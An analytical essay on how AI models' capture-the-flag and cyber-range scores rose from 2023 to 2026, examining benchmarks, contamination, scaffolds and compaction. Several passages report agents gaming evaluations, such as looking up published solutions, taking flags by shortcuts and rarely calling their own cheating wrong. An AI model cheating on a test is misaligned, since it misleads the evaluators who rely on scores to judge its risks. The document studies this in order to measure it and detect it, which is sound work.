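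The unsupported share was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. The Cybench scores were also oddly low. The median model got a flag in 36% of its attempts, while Kassianik and colleagues measured 94% for GPT-5.5 and 74% for Claude Opus 4.8 with a smaller budget. Something in the newer set-up probably lowered the agents' scores. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and took the flag from there. Lee and colleagues had also seen more infrastructure and execution failures with D-CIPHER than with the other scaffold they tested. If the target is unreachable, an agent can get the flag only by a shortcut, so broken connections would both lower the score and raise the unsupported share.

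Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. (Milner and colleagues print these figures as percentages, but they match the totals only as percentage points.) The drop was similar for all six models, so the correction mostly lowers scores overall, though it can reorder models that are close together. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. All six models were among the strongest available at the time, so the study can't show whether older models would have lost more or less.

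Deleting the leaky challenges wouldn't fix the problem. At least one model got the flag on 196 of the 240 challenges, and on 40% of those, some flags came from an executed attack and others didn't. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models.

Milner and colleagues used two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and took their main figures from the Claude judge. Security researchers then re-judged 92 of the flags without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of executed attack and 86.7% of the verdicts of exposed flag. These percentages fit 72 out of 77 and 13 out of 15, so the second rests on very few cases. If the researchers were right every time they disagreed, and the same error rates held across all the flags, the share of executed attacks would fall from 73% to about 70%.

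That is reassuring, but the judges worked without reference solutions. CAISI found that its own reviewer models became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. On a very easy challenge, a legitimate exploit can look like a shortcut, and Milner and colleagues concede that even a human reviewer can't always tell the difference. Some of the 151 exposed flags may therefore come from legitimate solutions to very easy challenges.

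### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent not to cheat. Kouremetis and colleagues at the company dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges with web search available. They ran each model with no rule, with a plain instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and with a severe warning that any cheating would count as a failure. Attempts that involved cheating produced 78 of the 210 captured flags (37%) with no rule and 11 of 185 (6%) with the severe warning.

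The 37% is far above CAISI's 0.3%, partly because the two figures measure different things. CAISI counted successful lookups as a share of all attempts, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any captured flag if the agent had tried to cheat, even if the cheating didn't help. Kouremetis and colleagues also gave the agents a search tool, and many of their models were newer.

The 21 models other than Grok 4.20 captured almost as many flags with the plain instruction as with no rule (204 versus 205). Their clean solves, meaning flags captured without any sign of cheating, rose from 130 to 174, so the models could solve many of the challenges they had been cheating on. The severe warning didn't raise the number of clean solves any further, and the number of captured flags fell to 181.

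Cutting off the internet is more reliable, but it also takes away legitimate help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* notes that agents went online mostly to install software, but also to read documentation or look up factored numbers in a public database. CAISI now runs coding tests offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit approved sites. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so an offline score may understate how much a model could help them.

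Reading transcripts catches faults that nobody anticipated, but it takes a lot of work. The attempts that Kouremetis and colleagues examined contained about 168,000 messages. AISI checks transcripts by hand for its published results and says that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. CAISI considered it infeasible to read everything by hand and used models as reviewers (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*). Model reviewers also make mistakes. The one that Kouremetis and colleagues used tended to miss cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and human review.

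A keyword search is little use by itself. When Milner and colleagues tried one on the command that first produced the flag, it marked 28% of executed attacks and 29% of unsupported flags as suspicious. Asking the model doesn't work well either, since models in AISI's tests described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Private challenges prevent both contamination and lookups, but someone has to write them and keep them secret. Challenges newer than the training cutoff needn't be secret, but they don't stay new for long. A live contest supplies new ones for a weekend or so, and then write-ups appear. Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their live runs often enough to calculate confidence intervals. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* describes another approach, FrontierCyber, in which Irregular gives models real systems with no planted flaws.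 There is no solution to leak, but nobody knows beforehand how hard a target is. The systems also change, so Irregular compares scores only within a fixed snapshot.

Evaluators can also rewrite old challenges. Honarvar and colleagues built a tool that alters a challenge's Python code without changing what the program does or how to exploit it. They made 24 versions of each of 16 challenges, then ran 13 model configurations five times on every version.

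| Change to the code | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| Added conditional statements that do nothing | 95.1% |
| Added loops that do nothing | 88.5% |
| Added loops, conditionals, functions and comments together | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with the original names replaced | 55.7% |
| Scrambled with an obfuscation tool | 28.4% |

Small changes made little difference, so the models weren't relying on familiar names or layouts. Most of their success can't have come from remembering the flags either. The rewritten programs still produce the same flags, so a model that recited them should have done as well on the scrambled version as on the others. The low scores at the bottom of the table don't show that the original scores were inflated, though, because scrambled code is harder for anyone to read and each run had a limit of 200,000 tokens.

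The method also works only with Python code and a working reference solution, which some InterCode-CTF challenges lacked. Fourteen of the 16 challenges came from that high-school set, and the researchers chose challenges that strong models could already solve.

### Could contamination explain the rise between generations?

A sceptic could argue that newer models score higher mainly because they have seen more write-ups. If so, the rise would be very weak evidence of how well models do against unfamiliar software. We would also expect newer models to improve a lot on old public challenges and hardly at all on unpublished ones.

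The best evidence for the sceptic comes from Lee and colleagues, who tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 180 NYU challenges from 2017 to 2023 and on the challenges in five live contests in 2025. The models ran in two scaffolds, with up to three attempts per challenge. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old challenges and 6.3% on the live ones. In a separate test on the old set, they told two of the models to use no prior knowledge of the challenge, and the solve rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. However, models may not be able to follow such an instruction, or may also hold back ordinary security knowledge.

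Contamination may well explain part of the gap between old and live challenges, but differences in difficulty may too. CTFtime's ratings suggest that the contests were about equally hard, though Lee and colleagues admit that these ratings are a coarse measure. For comparing models, it matters more that all three scored 2.2 to 2.4 times as high on the old set as on the live one, and ranked in the same order on both. Contamination could therefore double a model's score without explaining its lead over another model.

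Contamination or cheating could explain a rise in scores only if it were worse in the newer model. AISI found no clear trend of that kind among the five models it tested. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which takes its rates from AISI's charts, GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Kouremetis and colleagues provide a more direct check, because they report how many of the 23 Cybench challenges successive models solved cleanly.

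| Model | Flags captured, no rule | Clean solves, no rule | Clean solves, plain instruction | Clean solves, severe warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |

GPT-5.5 clearly beat GPT-5.4 in every column, so cheating doesn't explain its lead. Training on write-ups could still have helped it, but both models are recent enough to have seen write-ups of these challenges, which date from 2022 to 2024. The three Claude models are harder to rank, because Opus 4.8 has the fewest clean solves of the three with no rule, the most with the plain instruction, and the fewest again with the severe warning. Each figure comes from a single run per challenge, so some of this is luck, but a rule about cheating can easily change whether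 a newer model appears better or worse than an older one with a similar raw score.

Memorised solutions don't explain the results on unpublished tasks. AISI has measured rapid gains on tasks that outsiders can't readily run, and newer models have also done well in live contests, where no write-ups exist yet. Irregular reports that each newer generation improved measurably on FrontierCyber across several model families, though Help Net Security's account gives no scores. Contamination probably raises scores on old public challenges, but it can't be the main reason for the rise if models are also improving on tasks with no published solutions to remember. It matters more when comparing models released several years apart, because a model from early 2024 finished training before some of the Cybench write-ups existed, while a model from 2026 may have seen all of them.

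## Scores by model generation, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the best language models succeeded on fewer than 9% of the AI Security Institute's apprentice-level tasks, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In September 2026, OpenAI retired its internal CTF test because it had become saturated, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Scores were so near the maximum that the test no longer distinguished one model from another.

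Three series of scores cover most of that rise: Cybench, OpenAI's own challenges, and the tiers of the AI Security Institute (AISI). None kept the same challenges, scaffold and budget throughout, so the tables below list these conditions alongside the scores.

### Cybench

| Date | Model | Score | Attempts per challenge | Limit on an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | o1-preview | 10% | 1 | 15 steps |
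| 2024 | GPT-4o | 12.5% | 1 | 15 steps |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 1 | 15 steps |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% to 76%, depending on the analysis | 3, averaged | $2.10 |
| 2026 | DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.3% | 3, averaged | $2.10 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 3, averaged | $2.10 |

Zhang and colleagues published the 2024 scores with the benchmark, and Kassianik and colleagues measured the 2026 ones. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.5 is 76.5 points. Extra steps probably explain little of it, since GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt, not far above the old limit of 15. But GPT-5.5 could produce much longer reasoning at each step than the 2024 models, most of which could write only 2,000 tokens at a time. It also finished training long after write-ups of these challenges had appeared. The models did improve, but because of these differences the 76.5-point gap is not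 a precise measure of how much.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview scored at or near 100% in Anthropic's own tests, which used 35 of the 40 challenges. Leaving out five makes little difference, because a model that solved all 35 and failed the other five would still score 87.5%. The number of attempts matters more, and secondary accounts disagree about whether the Opus 4.6 figure is a single-attempt rate. The safest conclusion is that Opus 4.6 can solve nearly all of these challenges, though not necessarily on every attempt.

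The rerun's score for Opus 4.8 is lower than Anthropic's score for Opus 4.6. The budget is a more likely explanation than a decline in Claude's ability, because Opus 4.8's score in the rerun was very sensitive to the budget.

### OpenAI's challenges

OpenAI's series at the professional level continues from the 76% that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored in November 2025.

| Date | Model | Challenges | Result | Attempts and budget |
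| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Professional set | 76% | pass@12 from 16 attempts, up to 10 context windows |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Professional set | Highest up to then | pass@12 from 16 attempts, several context windows |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Professional set | Saturated | pass@12 from 16 attempts |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | New set of 63 | 96.7% | Several levels of reasoning effort |
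| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | None | Test retired | None |

In its launch announcement, OpenAI described GPT-5.2-Codex as a third jump in capability, which OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) attributes partly to compaction. OpenAI still judged the model too inconsistent for a High rating. Its next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February 2026 and was the first that the company treated as High at launch, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

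By April, GPT-5.5 had saturated the professional set, where the score had been 76% five months earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives this saturation as the reason for not testing GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting that runs the same model with more computation in parallel. Because the score is pass@12, GPT-5.5 may still have failed many individual attempts.

OpenAI then built a harder set of 63 challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, even with a lot of computing power. The *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced the set and reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had already saturated it with a score of 96.7%, less than five months after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex.

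The way OpenAI chose the challenges makes that jump look somewhat larger than it was. A model that solves a challenge one time in five will fail four attempts in a row 41% of the time ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). If OpenAI picks challenges on which GPT-5.3-Codex did badly, the model will have been merely unlucky on some of them and would probably do better on a second run. Such luck can't account for most of a score of 96.7%, but it makes GPT-5.3-Codex a poor baseline on this set.

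Models that were not used in the selection give a fairer comparison. On the new set, Sol came first, followed by GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4. Terra and Luna are the cheaper models in the GPT-5.6 family, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest, outscored GPT-5.4, the main model from two generations earlier. In the Cybench rerun, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Terra, 94.0% to 65.8%. Kassianik and colleagues limited spending and counted refusals as failures, which may explain the reversal.

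Sol's score of 96.7% means it failed the equivalent of about two challenges, so even a perfect successor could beat it by only about two. If two equally good models differed on just two challenges, one model would win both by chance half the time, so the test could no longer detect an improvement, however large. In September, OpenAI replaced the test and CVE-Bench with tests that mostly require models to exploit flaws in real software.

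Irregular's results show how an average can hide a skill that isn't improving. Each challenge in its Atomic suite tests one offensive skill in isolation, much as a CTF challenge does. OpenAI published the results for GPT-5.5 and Sol in June and added those for Astra in September.

| Skill | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network attack simulation | 100% | 98% | 100% |
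| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 92% | 91% | 100% |
| Evasion of defences | 54% | 56% | 52% |

Scores on two of the skills are at or near the maximum, while evasion scores hardly changed across three models. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, while its predecessors solved all 22. Since Astra averaged 100% on the other two skills, the two challenges it missed must have tested evasion. The suite is small, so a difference of two challenges means little, but nothing in these results suggests that evasion is improving along with exploitation, and an attacker needs both to stay inside a monitored network.

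### The AI Security Institute's tiers

AISI has 95 challenges in its four tiers, and models have worked their way up from the easiest.

| Date | Model | Tier | Average success | Attempts | Token budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Best available | Apprentice | Under 9% | 10 | 2.5 million |
| 2025 | Best available | Apprentice | About 50% | 10, later 5 | 2.5 million |
| By February 2026 | All leading models | Lower two tiers | 100% | 5 | 2.5 million |
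| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Expert | 48.6% | 5 | 50 million |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Expert | 52.4% | 5 | 50 million |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert | 68.6% | 5 | 50 million |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Expert | 71.4% | 5 | 50 million |

The first two rows come from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, and the scores in the others come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 99% of attempts at the practitioner tier, so only the expert tier can still measure further progress. According to the AI Security Institute, no model could complete an expert task before April 2025, so the best score on that tier rose from zero to about 70% in roughly a year.

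All four expert scores are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72. That three-success lead is too small to show that GPT-5.5 is better, and AISI treats the difference as within the margin of error.

The expert scores of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have each changed between measurements by more than the gap between the two models in the later figures. AISI first reported Mythos Preview's score as 73% in April, and the later comparison with GPT-5.5 lowered it to 68.6%. GPT-5.5's score rose from 66.7% in AISI's pre-release tests, which OpenAI published in the system card, to 71.4%. A chart of each model's first published figure would put Mythos Preview six points ahead, while a chart of the later figures would put GPT-5.5 three points ahead.

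The figure 71.4% also appears in the system card, but there it is GPT-5.4's pass@5. GPT-5.5's pass@5 was 90.5%, which fits solving 19 of 21 tasks at least once. By that measure, even the expert tier is close to saturation.

GPT-5.5 is probably better than GPT-5.4 on these tasks, but 21 tasks are too few to show by how much. The system card gives 52.4% ± 19.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 66.7% ± 15.9 for GPT-5.5, so the two ranges overlap heavily. The comparison is stronger than the overlap suggests because both models attempted the same tasks, and GPT-5.5 also led on pass@5. AISI later gave much narrower margins, ±8.0 for GPT-5.5 and ±8.7 for Mythos Preview. These are probably single standard errors, because doubling the GPT-5.5 figure gives almost exactly the system card's margin.

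AISI also ranks tasks by how long they take a human expert, and a chart based on length would reach its ceiling before one based on difficulty tier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite, with only 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Yet the same models failed about 30% of their attempts at expert-tier tasks with 20 times the budget, so the tasks they still fail can't mostly be the longest ones. AISI has since found a clearer difference between generations on a simulated network with working defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded there in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

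### Live contests

A live contest offers both new challenges and human opponents. For *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025), Reworr, Petrov and Volkov of the research group Palisade entered GPT-5 in three such contests. They pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a solution from ChatGPT didn't work, they showed ChatGPT the error message, and it corrected the solution.

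GPT-5 came 25th of 368 active teams in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the year's highest-rated contests, finishing between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. It came 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in the qualifying round of snakeCTF. At ASIS, it solved a cryptography challenge that only 32 teams solved. GPT-5 took 35 minutes, the fastest team took 25, and the median team that solved it took almost six hours. Times are counted from the challenge's release, so the human times may include hours that teams spent asleep or on other puzzles.

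Reworr and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of human experts. The 93% refers to teams that solved at least one challenge, and nothing shows that all those teams' members were experts. GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests, so a few solves were enough to place near the top tenth. The opponents weren't purely human either. Reworr and colleagues estimated that at least a quarter of participants in the CTF area at another event were using AI.

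None of these challenges existed when GPT-5 finished training, so it can't have memorized the solutions. Some strong teams couldn't beat it on these new puzzles in 2025, which shows that it could solve more than textbook exercises. But a person handled the input and output, so the result is closer to what someone with a ChatGPT subscription could do than to what an agent could do alone.

By 2026, teams were using AI so widely that contests were testing people and models together. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) drew on their own experience as players, observation of contests and three interviews. They report that in the qualifying round of DiceCTF, a difficult international contest, models solved every binary exploitation challenge except the hardest, which involved the Linux kernel.

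At Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Of the remaining three, one was a video game on a real console, one required players to trick the organisers in person, and one came as a file of about eight gigabytes, which was too large for the team's tools. The score reflects the players' skill as well as the AI's, since they chose what to give it and could correct it. But the remaining challenges suggest that a strong team with AI can now solve almost all of a standard contest made up of code and text.

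Macaulay and colleagues asked the organisers of a beginners' university contest about their AI policy. The organisers replied that they didn't need one because language models weren't much help. An agent the researchers had built later solved twenty of the challenges in under ten minutes.

AI has had mixed effects on the contests. One interviewee, who plays for a national team, found it demotivating that every challenge already had dozens of solves by the time he looked at it. Another had planned to learn cryptography but gave up because the model could do it for him. Some senior players have told organisers they won't compete unless AI is banned. At least one team reportedly spent about $8,000 on model credits in a single event. AI has also helped new players. One would probably have abandoned a challenge if an AI assistant hadn't identified the type of problem. Three interviews are too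 few to show how common these experiences are, but the spending and the quick solves make it unlikely that players are competing unaided.

This also makes it harder to build the next benchmark. If evaluators graded difficulty by first solve times from a 2026 contest, as Cybench does with older contests, they would partly be measuring the speed of other models. A challenge that takes an unaided team five hours might have a first solve time of 20 minutes, and a model that solved it would appear much less capable than it is.

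### Models or scaffolds?

Part of the rise in all three series could come from better scaffolds rather than better models. Macaulay and colleagues make the strongest version of this claim. From their reading of Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode, they conclude that on every benchmark the gap between a model with and without an agent scaffold is larger than the gap between successive model generations. They give no figures for either gap.

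If "alone" means without any tools, the claim is almost certainly true, since a model that can't run commands scores zero on a challenge like Sealed Record regardless of its ability. But that doesn't help explain the tables above, because every model in them had a scaffold. For those scores, the relevant comparison is between a basic scaffold and a better one.

On Cybench, a better terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by only 2.5 percentage points and lowered GPT-4o's by 7.5. In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the number of clean solves under a plain instruction from 9 to 17 out of 23, or 35 points. The same two models are 19 points apart on AISI's expert tasks. Both gaps are much larger than the gain from the better terminal, so if the claim is about improvements to scaffolds, these results contradict it.

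A poor setup can lower a new model's score to an old model's level, as the low Cybench scores with the D-CIPHER scaffold suggest. But the tables show no old model reaching its successor's level with a better scaffold.

Macaulay and colleagues also report that players noticed a sudden improvement in January and February 2026, which they attribute more to longer context windows than to any single new model. But context window length is a property of the model, so this explanation fits poorly with their view that scaffolds matter more than models.

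The two causes can also depend on each other. Let $Y_{m,s}$ be the score of model $m$ in scaffold $s$, with 0 for the old version of each and 1 for the new. The total rise is then

$$Y_{1,1} - Y_{0,0} = (Y_{1,0} - Y_{0,0}) + (Y_{0,1} - Y_{0,0}) + I$$

where the first bracket is the gain from changing only the model, the second is the gain from changing only the scaffold, and $I$ is whatever appears only when both change. Suppose an old model scores 20% in either scaffold, while a new model scores 40% in the old scaffold and 75% in the new one. The total rise is 55 points, of which 20 belong to the model, none to the scaffold, and 35 to the combination. Someone who tested only the new model would say that the scaffold added 35 points, and someone who tested only in the new scaffold would say that the model added all 55.

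Compaction needs both a scaffold that allows it and a model that can write usable summaries, so an older model might have gained very little from the same scaffold. OpenAI credits compaction with part of GPT-5.2-Codex's record score, but nobody outside the company can tell how large that part was without results for old and new models in scaffolds with and without compaction.

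## The rise from 27% to 76% in three months, examined

On 10 December 2025, OpenAI announced that its models' CTF scores had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It expected upcoming models to "continue on this trajectory" and said it would plan as though each new one could reach the High threshold. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High. The system card announcing that decision also includes an outside test in which the model did slightly worse than GPT-5.

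### Did both models take the same test?

Mostly. OpenAI describes the test in almost the same words in the system cards for the two models, but some conditions differ.

| Condition | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenges | Over 100 public challenges at three levels | Same selection rules, professional level only |
| Tools | Linux machine with common offensive tools | The same |
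| Attempts | 16 per challenge, scored as pass@12 | The same |
| Context | No mention of more than one window | Up to ten windows, with compaction |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum verbosity, above the highest setting for customers | Not stated for CTF challenges |

The 27% is almost certainly GPT-5's score at the professional level, the only level that OpenAI still reported by November. Luck can't explain the 49-point rise to 76%, because even if there were only 40 professional challenges, the margin of error on each score would be about 14 points.

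Reasoning effort may also have increased. On PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, OpenAI ran GPT-5 at "high" effort and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at "extra high". If it did the same for the CTF challenges, the newer model could reason for longer as well as use more context windows.

Starting from GPT-5 also makes the rise look faster than it was. OpenAI's best model on these challenges in August was o3, released in April, and OpenAI noted that GPT-5 didn't appear to improve on earlier releases. Measured from o3, the rise is smaller than 49 points and took seven months, so the average pace was under 7 points a month instead of about 16.

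GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 with extra training for coding, came out between the two models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) claims a "significant improvement" on CTF challenges without giving a figure, but the model's reported score is 50%. The score therefore rose 23 points between August and mid-September, and another 26 by November.

### How compaction works

OpenAI attributes much of the November gain to compaction. Security work fills a context window quickly because the agent tries many approaches and its tools print long logs. Without compaction, either the attempt ends when the window is full, or the scaffold deletes the oldest text and the agent loses its record of what it has already tried.

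With compaction, the agent continues from its own summary. Suppose the archive in Sealed Record ran on half a million lines of code. After reading part of it, the agent might write: "The listing page hides sealed records. The login page looks secure. I still need to check the page that displays a record." The next context window would start with those three sentences instead of thousands of lines of code.

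The summary has to be good, though, because if the agent wrongly noted that the display page was secure, it might never look there again, however many context windows it had left. OpenAI says GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is its first model natively trained to work across multiple windows, so the model had presumably practised writing summaries it could use later.

### Capability or elicitation?

If the public version of the model comes with compaction, attackers who use it benefit whether or not evaluators count the gain as part of the model's ability. The distinction matters a lot for forecasts, though, because a better set-up might also raise the scores of older models, and the same improvement can't be made twice.

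Better elicitation may explain part of the rise. OpenAI said it allowed ten windows "to ensure proper capability elicitation", and in August it had warned that GPT-5's results were probably lower bounds, since better scaffolding could raise them substantially. Suppose GPT-5 would have scored 45% with ten windows and good summaries. Then 18 of the 49 points would reflect the limits of the August test, and the other 31 would reflect the difference between the models.

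About half the rise seems to have come before compaction. OpenAI says that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat earlier models because it could work across several context windows, which suggests that GPT-5-Codex reached 50% without compaction. Compaction also doesn't reliably improve results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, turned it on for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in tasks where at least one earlier attempt had passed 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings.

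METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, got a similar result. It tested the model in a simple scaffold with automatic compaction and in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and the model seemed to do worse in both than in METR's standard scaffold. These tests used a model specially trained for compaction, so they can't show how an older model would have performed. But they make it less likely that extra context windows alone account for the 26-point difference between GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

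METR's time-horizon estimates give some support to the elicitation explanation. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, a gain of 20%, while the CTF score nearly tripled. METR designed its standard scaffold for long tasks, so better handling of long attempts may have mattered less in its tests. The estimates are very uncertain (the range for the newer model runs from 75 minutes to nearly six hours), and most of the tasks are general software work, so a model could have become much better at hacking without its time horizon changing much.

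I would guess that the rise combines a real improvement in GPT-5-Codex with a second gain that depended on both the new model and the new set-up. OpenAI could have settled the question by running GPT-5-Codex with ten windows and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with one.

### An outside test that found no improvement

Irregular tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and OpenAI published the results next to its own.

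| Difficulty | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
| Medium | 11 of 17 | 9 of 17 |
| Hard | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

GPT-5 solved 29 of the 41 challenges and its successor solved 26. This is weak evidence that the newer model was worse. Even if the two models differed on only three challenges, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time if the models were equally good. But the newer model had scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's challenges, so it should have come out clearly ahead on these.

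The most likely explanation is the test set-up. Irregular had access to scaffolding for compaction but too little time to experiment with it. Its tests of neighbouring models show how much the test conditions may have mattered.

| Date and model | Conditions | Network attack | Vulnerabilities | Evasion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 36 challenges, 50 turns | 49% | 35% | 51% |
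| November 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 41 challenges, compaction not fully used | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| December 2025, GPT-5.2-Codex | Medium and hard challenges only, 1,000 turns, compaction | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex | Subset of challenges, 1,000 turns, compaction | 86% | 72% | 53% |

Between November and December, the scores for network attacks and vulnerabilities roughly doubled, even though Irregular had left out the easy challenges. Longer attempts and working compaction are probably a better explanation for most of that rise than the new model, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI called its improvement over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench incremental. If so, the November test underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It may have underestimated GPT-5 as well, so we can't tell from these results which of those two models would have gained more from a better set-up.

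Evasion scores barely moved, as in Irregular's later tests, so longer attempts seem to help mainly with finding and exploiting flaws.

### OpenAI's cyber range

OpenAI's tests also included a *cyber range*, a simulated network in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. In one scenario, Online Retailer, the agent has to explore the network, break into a shop's systems, move between machines and collect data. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts.

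| Scenario | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online Retailer | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Azure SSRF | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Basic Command and Control | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Simple Privilege Escalation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Coffee Roasters (new) | No result | No result | No result | Pass |
| Financial Capital (new) | No result | No result | No result | Pass |
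| Leaked Token (new) | No result | No result | No result | Partial |
| Medium Command and Control (new) | No result | No result | No result | Fail |

One change from fail to pass is weak evidence that a model has improved. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 56% chance of passing, which takes one success in 16 attempts, so two models with that success rate would get different results about half the time. ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI system, for example, failed Simple Privilege Escalation in all 16 of its original attempts, then solved it once in 30 when OpenAI tested it again.

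GPT-5 failed all four scenarios and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed them all, which is much harder to put down to luck. If the two models were equally good at a scenario, the chance of the older one failing and the newer one passing would be at most one in four, or at most 1 in 256 for all four scenarios. The range results therefore support the view that the newer agent was better, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its extra context windows.

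The partial result is weaker than it looks. According to OpenAI, the model got through Leaked Token by using an unintended misconfiguration and completed only part of the planned route. OpenAI's next system card lists the same model as failing that scenario.

### Why OpenAI didn't classify the model as High

OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched these skills to the CTF challenges, the cyber range and CVE-Bench. OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High classification.

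GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was not consistent enough to meet OpenAI's High threshold. It scored a reported 80% on CVE-Bench, where OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges and counted single attempts. OpenAI's experts consider these vulnerabilities relatively straightforward, and the company argued that even occasional mistakes rule out the kind of large-scale operation the threshold describes. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, recommended against classifying the model as High. It also recommended harder tests and more effort to help outside testers draw out a model's full capabilities.

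The argument about consistency is convincing for a stealthy intrusion, but less so for a criminal who attacks thousands of poorly monitored websites and would be well satisfied with an 80% success rate.

The rule itself makes sense, because failing a necessary test is stronger evidence than passing one. Let $H$ mean that a model has High capability. After a failed test, the probability of $H$ is

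$$P(H \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(\text{fail} \mid H)\,P(H) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that the model is High. Suppose also that a High model would pass the test 95% of the time, and that a lesser model would pass 40% of the time because the test leaves out much of what a real attack requires. The probability then falls to 2% if the model fails but rises only to 37% if it passes.

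This reasoning depends on a High model nearly always passing. Suppose poor elicitation cuts the pass rates to 50% for a High model and 20% for a lesser one. A failure then lowers the probability that the model is High only to about 14%, which is too high to rule it out.

According to the November system card, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in one test of biological knowledge, so its result there doesn't measure what it knows. Irregular's scores may also misrepresent the model's ability, though less obviously. Because the model failed the hard challenges, Irregular reasonably concluded that it would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, but compaction might have changed those scores.

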